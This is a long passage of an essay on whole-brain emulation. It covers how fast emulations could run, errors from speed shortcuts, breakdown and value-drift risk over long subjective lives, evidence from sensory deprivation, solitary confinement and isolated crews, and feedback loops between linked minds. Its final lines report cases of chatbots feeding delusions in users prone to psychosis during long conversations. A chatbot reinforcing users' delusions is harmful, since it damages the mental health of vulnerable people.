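Changing an emulation's speed could produce the same illusion. Suppose its robot body responds in 25 milliseconds. At five times ordinary speed, this delay feels like 125 milliseconds, and the emulation gets used to it. When its operators return it to ordinary speed, the delay is a tenth of a second shorter than the emulation expects, and the body may seem to move before the emulation decides to move it. This would be disturbing to an emulation that hadn't been warned, though people in these experiments readjust within minutes.

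At a speed factor of 1,000, the same body would respond after 25 subjective seconds. There is no experimental evidence that people can learn to feel such a body as their own, but they can still operate it. When William Ferrell (1965) gave people a remote-controlled arm with delays of up to about three seconds, they soon began making one small movement at a time and waiting to see the result before making the next. An emulation could operate a slow robot this way while living in a virtual body that runs at the emulation's speed. The risk is greatest at moderate speeds, where the lag is noticeable but too short for the emulation to treat the body as a distant machine.

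### How fast an emulation could run

Hanson argues that emulations could run very fast because neurons are slow. According to *Scales*, a chapter of his book, nerve fibres carry signals at 0.5 to 120 metres a second, while signals in circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, which is one million to 300 million times faster. A neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 trillionths of a second. If a program needed 10,000 of these switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires, the emulation would run about a million times faster than a person. Hanson adds that this depends on cheap energy and cooling.

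He expects the cost of running an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed over most of this range. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he explains that many processors can share the work because the brain does so much in parallel. In his scenario, a typical emulation runs at about 1,000 times human speed.

In 2026 one analyst, working partly with an AI model, made a much lower estimate based on existing machines. It is a rough calculation for a detailed emulation running on 20,000 of the graphics processors that AI companies use. Each processor handles 4.3 million neurons and updates them every tenth of a millisecond of brain time, and all the processors must finish a step before any can start the next. Calculating one step takes about 11 microseconds. At five times real time, each step has to finish within 20 microseconds, which leaves some time for the processors to communicate. At ten times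 real time, only 10 microseconds are available, which is too short for the calculation alone. The analyst concludes that the limit is about five times real time with current connections between processors. The largest existing simulation of this kind, with 86 billion simplified neurons, ran 120 times slower than a brain.

The two estimates differ mainly because they assume different hardware. Hanson estimates how fast a mind could run on a purpose-built machine with the fastest known circuits, while the later calculation is for a particular set of general-purpose chips. The lower estimate may be too low even for those chips. Signals take a millisecond or more to travel between distant parts of the brain, so processors simulating those parts could exchange results once per millisecond of brain time instead of ten times. Engineers could also give each processor fewer neurons to simulate, though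 the machine would cost more.

But distance also limits the high figure. At a speed factor of 1,000, a millisecond of brain time lasts a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so the machine could fill a large building. At a million, light travels only 30 centimetres, so the machine would have to be about the size of a head while doing a million times a brain's work. A speed factor of 5 looks plausible for early emulations, while 1,000 requires hardware that nobody has built. The figure of a million comes from the limits of electronics, and no one has a design that would reach it.

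Operators would have a financial reason to run emulations fast. *Time flies when robots rule the earth* (Grace, 2015) points out that a mind running twice as fast needs about twice the computing power but no more memory. In the 2026 calculation, the machine needs most of its 20,000 processors just to store the synapses, and renting them costs about $40,000 an hour. An hour of the emulation's thinking therefore costs about $40,000 at ordinary speed, but about $8,000 at five times that speed on the same machine.

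### Accuracy that engineers trade for speed

The cheapest way to run a model faster is to calculate less. Engineers can take longer time steps, store numbers less precisely or leave out weak synapses. Each shortcut changes the function F in the scaling argument, so the argument no longer guarantees that the mind stays the same.

Time steps that are too long can do subtle or obvious damage. Suppose the current through a synapse fades with a time constant of 2 milliseconds, so that 13.5% of it should remain after 4 milliseconds. The simplest method multiplies the current by (1 − step/2) at each step, with the step measured in milliseconds. With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, 12.9% remains, which is close. With steps of 1 millisecond, only 6.3% remains, so inputs that arrive a few milliseconds apart add up less than they should. With steps of 5 milliseconds, the current is multiplied by −1.5 each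 time, so it alternates between positive and negative and grows until the simulation fails. Better methods avoid this failure, but engineers would have to check them for every process in the model.

Low precision could stop an emulation from learning while leaving its ability to converse intact. A common format for fast calculation keeps about three significant digits. If a learning rule strengthens a synapse by 0.01% at a time, the computer rounds the result back to the old value, so even a thousand such updates have no effect. Brief, intense experiences might still change synapses, but habits and skills that build up slowly would not form. The 2026 calculation allows for this problem by storing some of the learning variables more precisely. It also suggests leaving out the weakest 50 to 90% of synapses to save memory, but acknowledges that nobody has validated this for a detailed brain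 simulation.

Engineers can test for these errors at ordinary speed by giving the simplified model and the detailed one the same inputs and comparing the results. If only the simplified model becomes strange, the simplification is the cause. A short comparison would miss slow errors in learning, however, and the detailed model might be too expensive to run for years.

### More time in which to break down

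Even if a fast emulation were perfectly accurate and its virtual world well designed, a person scanned at age 40 and run at 1,000 times normal speed would pass the longest documented human lifespan, 122 years, after 30 days. At a million times normal speed, this would take 43 minutes. There is no human evidence about how a mind behaves beyond that age.

The simplest estimate assumes that the danger never changes. Let the hazard rate, h, be the chance of breakdown per unit of subjective time, given that none has happened yet. In a short outside interval dt, the emulation lives through k dt, so its chance of breaking down is hk dt. Over an outside time T, its chance of never breaking down is

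exp(−hkT)

Psychotic disorders, in which people lose contact with reality, provide a rough value for h. Hannah Jongsma and colleagues (2019) pooled studies from many countries and found 26.6 new cases per 100,000 person-years, so h is about 0.000266 per year. After one outside year at a speed factor of 1,000, hkT is 0.266, and the chance of at least one breakdown is about 23%. At a factor of 5, the chance is 0.13%. At a factor of a million, a breakdown is almost certain.

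Speed looks dangerous in these figures because they compare emulations that live for different lengths of subjective time. An emulation doing a job that takes ten subjective years has a 0.27% risk at any speed, because a faster copy finishes sooner. Other dangers, such as hardware failures, power cuts and owners going bankrupt, depend on outside time. If their hazard rate is g per outside year, a job of S subjective years carries a total hazard of hS + gS/k, so running faster reduces the risk. Hanson makes the same point about emulations that retire to very low speeds. They hardly age, but the society that maintains them may collapse before they have lived for much subjective time.

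Speed does reduce the time operators have to react. The faulty learning rule described earlier, which goes wrong by a tiny amount each day, needs about a subjective year to do serious damage. At ordinary speed, the operators have about a year to notice the problem. At a speed factor of 1,000, they have less than nine hours, most of which could pass overnight while they are asleep.

### Whether the risk stays constant

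The 23% figure is only an illustration, because Jongsma and colleagues were not studying emulations. It counts first diagnoses, and many of those patients recover, so it is too high as an estimate of lasting breakdown from psychosis. But it excludes severe depression, dementia and everything else that can disable a mind. Some causes, such as drug use, would affect an emulation only if somebody simulated them, and errors in the copy would add new causes.

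The hazard rate also varies between people and over a lifetime. Psychosis often begins in the late teens and twenties, so someone scanned at 50 has already passed through the most dangerous years. Differences between people matter even more over a long run. Suppose 5% of people carry all the risk and the other 95% are immune. The vulnerable group's hazard rate must then be twenty times the average, or 0.00532 a year. After 1,000 subjective years, almost all of them would have broken down, so the total would be about 5% of people, rather than the 23% expected if everyone had the same rate. The true figure probably lies between these extremes. Data from human lifetimes can't show which assumption is closer, because both predict almost the same number of cases over 50 years.

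The risk would be much higher if the hazard rate rose over time. On Overcoming Bias, Hanson writes that a few systems have a constant chance of failing, but in most complex systems the chance rises as they decay. Suppose the hazard rate starts at 0.000266 per subjective year and doubles every 100 subjective years. The cumulative risk then reaches about 24% after 300 years and about 70% after 500. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would live through those 500 years in six months. The doubling time is invented, but almost any steady rise would eventually affect the risk more than the differences between people do.

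The stability of a sped-up mind therefore depends largely on whether a mind decays even when its body doesn't. An emulation's hardware can be replaced and its model neurons don't die, so if it grows more fragile, the cause must be in what it has learned.

### Minds that harden with experience

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects brains, like other complex systems that adapt, to become inflexible as they fit themselves to particular circumstances. He thinks that after a few subjective centuries an emulation couldn't compete with younger ones and would have to retire. On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he guessed that a typical emulation would live for about a century before becoming too fragile to compete. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, an emulation that can no longer earn its keep could run very slowly on its savings, go into storage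 or face deletion.

Hanson mostly uses "fragile" to mean bad at adapting to new work, which isn't the same as breakdown. An old craftsman who refuses to learn a new tool can still be sane. But an inflexible mind could break down if its circumstances changed and it couldn't adapt.

Hanson's evidence comes largely from other systems. Companies struggle to abandon the products that made them successful, and programmers often find that old software has become too tangled to change. Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?* describes his disagreement with the computer scientist Daniel Lemire, who argues that Linux has become more flexible over decades of patching. The operating system began on ordinary PCs and now runs phones and much of the internet. Hanson replies that such systems last because their basic architecture still suits the problem. People can add to them easily, but changing the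 architecture gets harder as more is built on it. In the 2025 podcast episode *Software Rot & the Economics of Code*, he still says that large codebases inevitably rot.

Hanson's distinction between a system's architecture and additions to it fits the emulation question quite well. New facts and friends are additions, while a person's basic way of thinking is closer to architecture. But the theory is difficult to test, because Hanson can explain any old system that stays healthy by saying that its architecture happened to suit it. No one knows how many centuries of experience the architecture of a human brain can hold.

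Lemire agrees that people become rigid, and says in another post that the more people know, the less open they are to new experiences, regardless of biology (Lemire, 2015). But he partly blames incentives. Someone who has programmed in one language for five years has a large advantage in it, which they lose by starting another. If incentives are the main cause, an emulation with savings and unlimited time could decide to become a beginner again.

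Artificial learning systems make it easier to study the effects of experience separately from those of biological ageing, because their parts don't age. In people, the two accumulate together. Michael Ramscar and colleagues (2014) trained computer models on different amounts of language and found that the models with more to search through showed some of the slowness that psychologists usually attribute to decline in the elderly. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues (2024) gave neural networks thousands of tasks in succession and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning. In one test, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task.

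Those results support Hanson's claim that experience alone can make a learner rigid. Dohare and colleagues kept the networks learning well by repeatedly resetting a small proportion of the least useful units to random values. A similar treatment might keep an emulation flexible, but it would mean editing the emulation's brain, and it could erase childhood memories held in units that contribute little to the current task.

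### Room for memories

A very long life might also fill up the brain, though this seems a distant problem when measured in bits. Thomas Landauer (1986) estimated that people retain about a billion bits over a lifetime. The human brain has roughly 170 trillion synapses, and in 2015 Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated from rat tissue that each could store about 4.7 bits, for a total of about 800 trillion bits. That is enough for about 800,000 lifetimes.

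The usable capacity must be much smaller, because the same synapses take part in many memories and new memories disturb old ones. In a classic model by the physicist John Hopfield, a network can store about 0.14 random patterns per neuron, so a network of 1,000 neurons can recall up to about 140 patterns well. If it learns many more than that, it loses almost all of them at once. Models whose synapses can't grow beyond a fixed strength avoid this collapse by overwriting the oldest memories.

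People forget gradually, so their brains seem closer to the second kind of model. If so, a long-lived emulation would stay sane and able to learn while it lost its memories of its original life. If half of its remaining memories from before the scan faded every 50 subjective years, about a thousandth would be left after 500 years, which is six months of outside time at a speed factor of 1,000. This may be too pessimistic, since old memories tend to fade more slowly than new ones and people refresh the ones they revisit. The emulation could also keep a diary, but it would eventually read about its parents without remembering them.

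### Values over a very long life

Long-term studies give some idea of how much people's personalities change over time. Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio (2000) combined studies that had tested the same people twice, about seven years apart on average. They measured how well people kept their positions relative to each other, using a correlation where 1 means an unchanged order and 0 means no relation. The correlation rose from 0.31 in childhood to 0.74 between the ages of 50 and 73. This fits the idea that personality becomes more stable with age, although a later review by Wiebke Bleidorn and colleagues (2022) found that most of the increase happens by young adulthood.

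Even a correlation of 0.74 allows a lot of change over longer periods. If it shrank by the same factor every seven years, it would be only about 0.07 after 63 years. Mathew Harris and colleagues (2016) studied almost exactly that interval, collecting new ratings at age 77 for 174 Scots whose teachers had rated their characters at 14. Simple comparisons found no significant stability in any of the six traits, though a more careful analysis found some stability in how steady people's moods were. Different people made the ratings at the two ages, which would hide some of the stability. Rodica Damian and colleagues (2019) used questionnaires that Americans filled in themselves at about 16 and again about 50 years later, and found that people kept a modest part of their ranking relative to one another.

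This difference suggests two ways a mind could change over centuries. If each year's changes are independent and nothing pulls the person back, the changes form a random walk, and the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of time. After 10,000 years, it is 100 times the typical change in one year. If temperament keeps pulling the person back towards a settled character, the distance levels off. Damian's results suggest some pull exists. It may come from genes, whose effects an emulation would keep in its cell properties, or from stable families, jobs and friends, which the emulation might lose. Personality is also only a rough guide to values, since two equally conscientious people can work for opposite causes.

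In a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong applies this worry to proposals to follow the moral conclusions that a copy of someone reaches after ten thousand years of thought. He says this risks value drift, because thinking about a problem for that long also changes the thinker. One commenter fears the opposite, that opinions from the copy's youth would harden into a system with no connection to reality. Both could happen to the same mind if its values drifted for a few centuries and then became fixed.

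Another commenter points out that acting after less thought has its own dangers. He suggests running several slightly different copies for periods from a week to ten thousand years, then checking how much they agree before reading their answers. Agreement would be reassuring, but copies of one person might also agree because they share a bias and have drifted in the same direction. A record of the starting point would help detect this. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that advanced AI would let people preserve very detailed specifications of values, and a stored copy of the original mind could serve as one. Someone could wake the copy and ask whether it accepts its successor's reasons, though it might reject a real moral discovery as readily as a mistake.

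Armstrong prefers a much narrower task, in which ten copies of him each spend a subjective week on the same ten theorems. At the constant hazard rate used above, the chance that any of the ten develops a psychotic disorder is about 1 in 20,000, compared with 93% for one copy that thinks for ten thousand years.

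## Isolation and the loss of a body

Those odds come from people who had bodies and, mostly, other people around them. An emulation has no body unless somebody simulates one, and at high speed it may have nobody to talk to. Some writers think losing a body would be enough to drive an emulation mad, however accurate the copy.

### Dourado's argument

Eli Dourado, in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, disputes his former teacher Hanson's prediction that emulations will transform the economy. He argues that human brains are adapted to the life of Stone Age foragers. Physiology changes more slowly than culture, and an emulation's physiology would not evolve at all. Dourado thinks this mismatch already causes mental illness, and says that 15% of people in developed countries are severely depressed. He considers losing the body a much larger change than moving from foraging to office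 work. Engineers could imitate a forager's diet, sunlight and exercise, but for each factor they controlled, there might be thousands they had never considered. He concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, and he doubts that later versions would do much better.

The evidence that modern life makes people ill is weaker than Dourado suggests. Evelyn Bromet and colleagues (2011) compared surveys from 18 countries and found that about 15% of people in the richer ones had experienced a major depressive episode at some point in their lives. In the past year, 5.5% had, compared with 5.9% in the poorer countries. None of these were forager societies, so the comparison doesn't refute Dourado. But even on his own figures, most people cope with the mismatch. His conclusion that an emulation would almost certainly go insane depends on the assumption that life as an emulation would be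 a much more extreme change.

His claim about thousands of unknown factors is also less worrying than it sounds, because almost everything in the environment affects the brain through nerves or through the blood, which carries hormones, nutrients and immune signals. Engineers who reproduced the brain's normal inputs from both wouldn't need to list every cause of those inputs. They would still need good recordings of them, and nobody has a complete set for even one person.

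In *Uploading the human mind to a computer*, the neuroscientist Dobromir Rahnev (2025) shares some of Dourado's concern but disagrees with his conclusion. He expects uploading to work eventually, though probably not within a century. An uploaded brain would need the inputs it always had, including touch, smell, a heartbeat and a daily rhythm. Rahnev notes that people who have trouble sensing hunger, thirst or pain often have mental health problems, and he warns that even small distortions in the simulation could have serious mental effects.

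### What a good virtual body must include

Hanson's emulations live in virtual reality, with bodies, offices and colleagues. If the simulation is good enough, they aren't disembodied and Dourado's argument doesn't apply to them. Some senses need a better simulation than others.

People can lose most of their sense of touch and stay sane. In 1971, when Ian Waterman was 19, an illness destroyed his sense of touch and of the position of his limbs from the neck down. He could no longer stand or feed himself, although his muscles still worked. Over many months he learned to move again by watching his limbs and planning each movement. He still fell over if the lights went out while he was standing, but he went on to have a career. An emulation without touch might be clumsy and tired but still rational.

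An inaccurate sense of balance can be worse than none. People get seasick when their eyes and the balance organs in their inner ears send conflicting signals about how they are moving. People whose balance organs no longer work don't get seasick. So a virtual body with a slightly inaccurate sense of balance might make an emulation feel sick for as long as it was moving, whereas a body with no sense of balance would leave it unsteady.

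Hunger is different because a missing signal can cause it. Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and when the level is low, the brain responds as if the body were starving. A few people are born unable to make leptin, and they are ravenous from infancy, however much they eat, until they get leptin injections. If engineers left out leptin because an emulation needs no food, the emulated person could be desperately hungry all the time.

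The heartbeat also affects emotion. Brian Hsueh and colleagues (2023) used light to drive the hearts of mice at up to 900 beats a minute, well above their normal rate, and the mice became more cautious in exposed places. The effect weakened when the researchers silenced part of the insular cortex, which receives signals from inside the body. People can live without the heart's own nerves, which surgeons cut during a transplant. But pressure sensors in the neck arteries also signal each beat, and if those signals stopped, the brainstem would react as if blood pressure had collapsed. An emulation would need at least a plausible pulse that sped up when the emulation was frightened and slowed down when it rested.

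A good virtual body therefore doesn't need every sensation, but it must avoid false alarms. Engineers could learn a lot about which signals matter by studying patients who lack one. But these patients can't show what happens when dozens of signals are slightly wrong at once, as they might be in an early emulation.

### Volunteers with little to see, hear or touch

The best-known experiments on losing sensation took place at McGill University in Montreal in the early 1950s. William Bexton, Woodburn Heron and Thomas Scott published the first results in 1954. According to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*, students earned $20 a day for lying on a soft bed in a soundproofed cubicle. They wore goggles that let in only a foggy glow, and cardboard gauntlets over thick gloves to dull their sense of touch.

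The researchers planned to observe the students for six weeks. According to PBS's *What Does Solitary Confinement Do to Your Mind*, nobody lasted more than seven days. Nearly all the students found they couldn't think clearly about anything for long, and several hallucinated. One man saw only dogs, and another only eyeglasses.

Expectation probably explains some of this. Martin Orne and Karl Scheibe (1964) left volunteers in an ordinary room for four hours without restricting their senses. Those who had first signed a release form and been shown a panic button had more of the supposed symptoms of deprivation than those who thought they were in a comparison group. People can also last longer than seven days. John Zubek's group at the University of Manitoba later got volunteers through 14 days of similar monotony, though their brain rhythms gradually slowed.

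These volunteers still had a heartbeat, an appetite, a sense of balance and a bed they could feel. A brain model with no inputs would lose far more than they did. The experiments support Rahnev's view that nobody should run a model that way, but they provide little evidence about an emulation whose virtual world is merely dull.

### Prisoners in solitary confinement

Prisons have isolated people for much longer than any laboratory has. In August 1979 the state prison at Walpole, Massachusetts, shut the solid steel outer doors of its isolation cells and removed the prisoners' radios, televisions and all reading matter except a Bible. Some of the prisoners sued. In *Psychopathological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, the psychiatrist Stuart Grassian (1983) describes interviews with 14 of them. They had spent between 11 days and 10 months in isolation, with a median of two months.

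Eleven prisoners had become painfully sensitive to ordinary noises or smells. Ten described massive anxiety, and seven described hallucinations, distorted perceptions or a sense of unreality. Four had been through periods of confusion that they only partly remembered. One man often couldn't tell whether he had really heard the guards talking, so he would ask the prisoner in the next cell, who sometimes heard things the man hadn't. "I know one of us is crazy, but which one?" he said. People normally check their perceptions against those of others, and an isolated emulation would also lose this check.

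The study had no comparison group, and the men had a legal reason to sound ill, although Grassian found that they tended to play down their symptoms. State law gave them a break from isolation of at least 24 hours every 15 days, and all of them said they felt better soon after it began, usually within a few hours. This suggests that most of their symptoms were a reaction to the conditions rather than a lasting breakdown.

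In *Mental Health Issues in Long-Term Solitary and "Supermax" Confinement* (2003), the psychologist Craig Haney says that negative psychological effects had been found in every published study of involuntary isolation in which participants were isolated for more than ten days and couldn't end the isolation themselves. But a 2001 Canadian study by Ivan Zinger and colleagues followed prisoners for up to two months and found that they improved overall. Critics objected that many prisoners had refused to take part or dropped out.

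### The Colorado study

A larger study, *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation* (O’Keefe, Klebe and colleagues, 2010), then challenged the consensus. It compared men in long-term isolation in Colorado with similar men in ordinary prisons and with disturbed prisoners in a psychiatric prison. Of the 302 men approached, 270 agreed to take part. About every three months for a year, they filled in questionnaires on anxiety, depression, psychosis, hostility and other symptoms.

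All the groups improved a little at first and then stayed much the same, although the researchers had expected the isolated men to get worse, especially those who were already mentally ill. About 20% of the men improved and 7% got worse. The isolated men had many of the symptoms Grassian had described, but they had them at the start, and so did most of the comparison groups.

In *“Fatal Flaws” in the Colorado Solitary Confinement Study*, Grassian (2010) replied that the questionnaires were worthless because prisoners have good reasons to hide weakness. He pointed to the prison's own records of 37 psychiatric emergencies among the 59 mentally ill men in isolation, compared with three among the 33 in ordinary prisons. Haney, quoted by the campaign group Solitary Watch (2026), later called the study's problems insurmountable, partly because the groups weren't comparable.

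In *Reflections on Colorado's Administrative Segregation Study* (National Institute of Justice, 2017), one of the Colorado researchers answers the critics. She says the prisoners reported far more distress than ordinary people do, so they can't have been hiding all of it. The emergency records used very broad criteria, and one man with a long history of self-harm accounted for many of the entries. About twice as many men had emergencies in the psychiatric prison as in isolation, but this doesn't show that psychiatric care is more harmful than isolation.

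Grassian's evidence is less dramatic if we count men instead of emergencies. The average number of emergencies per man was about seven times higher in isolation. But *Shedding Light on “the Hole”* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reports that 20% of the mentally ill men in isolation (ten men) had thoughts or acts of self-harm, compared with 8% (two men) in ordinary prisons. Chance could explain a difference between groups that small.

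The timing of the tests is a more serious problem. The men had spent an average of about 30 days in segregation before their first test. At Walpole, some men had severe symptoms within weeks, so the Colorado study could have missed the initial harm. Colorado's isolation was also relatively mild, since prisoners could earn televisions and extra family visits. The study is decent evidence that many men don't keep deteriorating over a year in such conditions, but the researchers warn against applying it to harsher prisons or longer periods.

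### What the pooled studies add

Luigi and colleagues combined five studies with 4,517 prisoners and found that isolated prisoners had moderately worse symptoms, by 0.45 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner is worse off than about two thirds of prisoners who weren't isolated. Psychotic symptoms were also more common, though isolation seems to cause full psychotic disorders only rarely.

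Giguère, Dellazizzo and colleagues (2025), in *Association between mental illness and disciplinary confinement*, found that prisoners with a mental disorder had 23% higher odds of being sent to punitive isolation. This could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because the effect grew to 0.51 when Luigi and colleagues left out the one study in which every prisoner was mentally ill.

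The figures for self-harm are much worse. Giguère and colleagues cite a study of 134,188 people in New York City jails in which punitive isolation was associated with roughly ten times the odds of self-harm. Some of these people may have hurt themselves to get out of isolation, as one of the Walpole prisoners said he had done, so the increase may reflect desperation as well as disordered thinking.

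### Crews who are cut off together

Antarctic stations are isolated too, but the people who spend the winter there have company. Lawrence Palinkas and colleagues (2004) studied Americans who had wintered at McMurdo and the South Pole, and found that about 5% had symptoms that met the criteria for a psychiatric disorder. Sleep problems and low mood were common. Aircraft normally don't land at the South Pole for about eight months, so people who want to leave during that time usually can't.

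The longest simulated space flight, Mars-500, sealed six men inside a mock spacecraft in Moscow for 520 days in 2010 and 2011. Mathias Basner and colleagues (2014) tested them every week. One man reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks, and the two men with the most stress and exhaustion accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. Two others had no noticeable problems, and all six finished the mission.

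These crews had passed medical and psychological screening, had useful work and knew when they would go home. Their results are reassuring for a carefully chosen group of emulations that share a virtual office and run at the same speed, but they can't be used to predict how one emulation would manage alone.

### People who can barely move

Locked-in syndrome comes closest to the ordinary idea of losing one's body. Damage to the brainstem leaves people awake and able to think but paralysed, though they can often still blink and move their eyes up and down. *A survey on self-assessed well-being* (Bruno and colleagues, 2011) asked members of a French patients' association how they felt. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 72% said they were happy and 7% wanted euthanasia, according to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*. Yet 58%, including some who said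 they were happy, did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped.

The same paper describes a follow-up study by Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*. They surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly three quarters said their quality of life had stayed the same or improved. The degree of physical disability in 2007 didn't predict quality of life in 2013.

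These figures are probably too optimistic for the whole group, because they leave out people who died or couldn't communicate. But Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note that patients report a better life than their relatives and carers assume.

This evidence doesn't support Dourado's argument. Locked-in patients have lost most of their movement but kept much of their sensation. They can hear, and 49% of the 51 patients in the *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* reported pain. They also have company, and 82% in Bruno's survey were satisfied with their personal relationships. An emulation that could hear, feel and talk to people it loved might cope with being unable to move.

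### Which loss does the damage

An isolated emulation could lose sensation, company, control over its situation and any idea of when the isolation will end. Most of the human cases combine several of these losses.

| Case | Sensation | Company | Control over leaving | End date | Longest period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGill students | very restricted | almost none | could quit | six weeks at most | 7 days |
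| Walpole prisoners | restricted | almost none | none | often unclear | 10 months |
| Colorado prisoners | monotonous | limited | could earn privileges | none fixed | 1 year of testing |
| Antarctic winterers | monotonous | a small group | none in deep winter | known | about 8 months |
| Mars-500 crew | monotonous | five others | could quit | known | 520 days |
| Locked-in patients | partly kept | kept | none | none | 6 years of follow-up |

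The McGill experiments come closest to testing the loss of sensation by itself, though the students were also nearly alone. Several hallucinated within days, even though they could leave whenever they liked and knew that the experiment would end. At Walpole, closing the doors took away daylight, fresh air, conversation, radio and books at once, so nobody can say which mattered most.

Comparing prisoners with winterers suggests that being unable to leave doesn't by itself make most people ill. But winterers choose to go, and Luigi and colleagues note that prisoners may be as troubled by how staff treat them as by the isolation itself.

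Uncertainty about when isolation will end is the hardest to study, because prisons that impose indefinite terms usually impose harsher conditions too. Archy de Berker and colleagues (2016) tested uncertainty separately in the laboratory by giving 45 volunteers mild electric shocks. The volunteers were more stressed when they had a 50% chance of a shock than when they were certain to get one. An emulation would therefore plausibly cope better if it knew when somebody would return, though the volunteers waited seconds, not years.

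People may tolerate isolation much better when they choose it. Christopher Knight lived in the Maine woods for 27 years from 1986, stealing food and books from nearby cabins and almost never speaking to anyone. When the police caught him, he was odd and uncomfortable with people, but coherent. He is one man with an unusual liking for solitude, so his case shows only that a person can be coherent after decades almost alone.

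### Alone for a weekend

Suppose an operator leaves an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed from 6 p.m. on Friday to 6 p.m. on Sunday. It has a decent virtual body and a comfortable room, but nobody to talk to. Those 48 hours last 2,000 days for the emulation, or about five and a half years.

By 6:10 on Friday evening, the upload has been alone for longer than any of the McGill students. It passes the median for the Walpole prisoners before 7:30 and the full year of the Colorado study shortly before 3 a.m. At 6:30 on Saturday morning, it passes the 520 days of Mars-500, whose crew had each other for company. The remaining 35 hours are about four more years for the upload.

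The total is 286 times as long as the longest stay at McGill, 33 times the median at Walpole and more than five times as long as the Colorado study. Some prisoners have been isolated for longer. Albert Woodfox spent more than four decades in solitary confinement in Louisiana, almost without a break, and wrote a lucid memoir after his release in 2016. But he had books and could talk to men in nearby cells, one of whom he taught to read.

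Giguère and colleagues cite a Louisiana survey in which each 90-day stay in punitive isolation raised the odds of later self-harm by about 3%. As a very rough extrapolation, if this increase compounded over the 22 such periods in the emulation's weekend, the odds would nearly double. The true effect could be much larger, because the prisoners had guards, meals and neighbours, which the emulation would lack.

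The relief that helped the Walpole prisoners would be hard to provide. To give the emulation a day of company every 15 days, somebody would have to visit every 22 minutes and stay for 86 seconds. The two could hold a conversation only if the visitor were another emulation running at the same speed, or if the isolated one slowed down.

It would be much easier to pause the emulation on Friday evening, so that no subjective time passes, or to run it at ordinary speed, so that it spends only two days alone. The emulation could also have its own pause button, but someone as confused as those at Walpole might not think to press it. The operator should therefore also set the program to pause automatically if the emulation goes a subjective week without company, which takes ten minutes of real time.

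## Connecting a mind to other software or other minds

Company would help an isolated emulation. Its operators could put a second emulation in the same virtual room, link the two directly through their model neurons, or link one of them to a program. The risks depend on what the connection carries and in which direction, and on whether the emulation can examine what it receives before being affected by it.

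### Four kinds of connection

The most familiar way to connect a mind to software is through the senses. An emulated accountant, for example, might read figures on a virtual screen and type her replies. Information passes both ways, but only as pictures, sounds and actions, so she can doubt what the program shows her, or close it. The program can still harm her if its mistakes are convincing, or if she relies on it for so much of her thinking that she can't cope without it.

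A new sense or limb would send signals straight into an emulation's sensory areas or take commands from its motor areas. The emulation might feel magnetic north as a pressure in its chest, or move a third arm. Its brain would have to learn what the signals mean, which could disturb its sense of the body it already has. The emulation might also suffer if somebody took the new sense or limb away.

Shared memory places knowledge from outside among an emulation's own memories. The transfer can go one way or both ways, but the two minds don't affect each other from moment to moment. The danger is that the emulation may not know where a memory came from, a mistake people already make. In 1995 Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 adults a made-up story about getting lost in a shopping mall as a child and said it came from a relative. About a quarter came to remember it at least partly.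 A copied memory would be harder to reject, because the emulation would have no separate record to check it against.

In direct two-way coupling, activity on each side drives activity on the other. An emulation can't examine an incoming signal before it takes effect, because the signal has already altered the neurons that would examine it. A disturbance on one side can also pass to the other and come back.

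### How a loop multiplies a disturbance

Suppose an emulation works with a program that responds to its mood, and some problem at work adds one unit of anxiety in every round of exchange between them. If a fraction g of the emulation's anxiety returns to it through the program, its anxiety A settles where

A = 1 + gA, so A = 1/(1 − g)

The loop doubles the original disturbance when g is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when g is 0.9. At 1 the anxiety never settles, and above 1 it keeps growing even after the problem at work ends. Recovery also slows as g approaches 1. Once the problem ends, the anxiety halves in one round if g is 0.5, but takes about seven rounds if g is 0.9.

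Two emulations can be unstable together even if each is stable alone. Suppose Ann and Ben are emulations who each feed half of their anxiety back to themselves by brooding, and a link passes a fraction c of each one's anxiety to the other. Only Ann has a problem at work.

Ann = 1 + 0.5 × Ann + c × Ben

Ben = 0.5 × Ben + c × Ann

Without a link, Ann's anxiety settles at 2 and Ben's at 0. If the link's strength, c, is 0.4, Ann's settles at 5.6 and Ben's at 4.4, although nothing has happened to him. If c is 0.5, neither settles. Engineers who tested Ann and Ben separately would miss this fault.

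A disturbance that grows by 5% each round is more than a hundred times larger after 100 rounds. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed and exchanging signals once per subjective minute would complete those rounds in six seconds of outside time.

The formula treats g as fixed, which is realistic only for small disturbances. Neurons have a maximum firing rate, and people get tired, bored or suspicious. A real loop with g above 1 would therefore end in a high but bounded state, like the stuck smell circuit in the simulated fly, or in something like a seizure. Learning can also change g from one day to the next, and a single number can't describe a loop that changes what someone believes rather than how strongly they believe it. Even so, the same small increase in g can be harmless when g is low and serious when g is near 1. An increase from 0.5 to 0.55 raises the multiplication from 2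 to 2.2, while an increase from 0.9 to 0.95 raises the multiplication from 10 to 20.

### Delusions in long conversations with chatbots

Many people have already been in roughly this kind of loop while talking to a chatbot for hours. The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, and by 2025 doctors and journalists were describing such cases.

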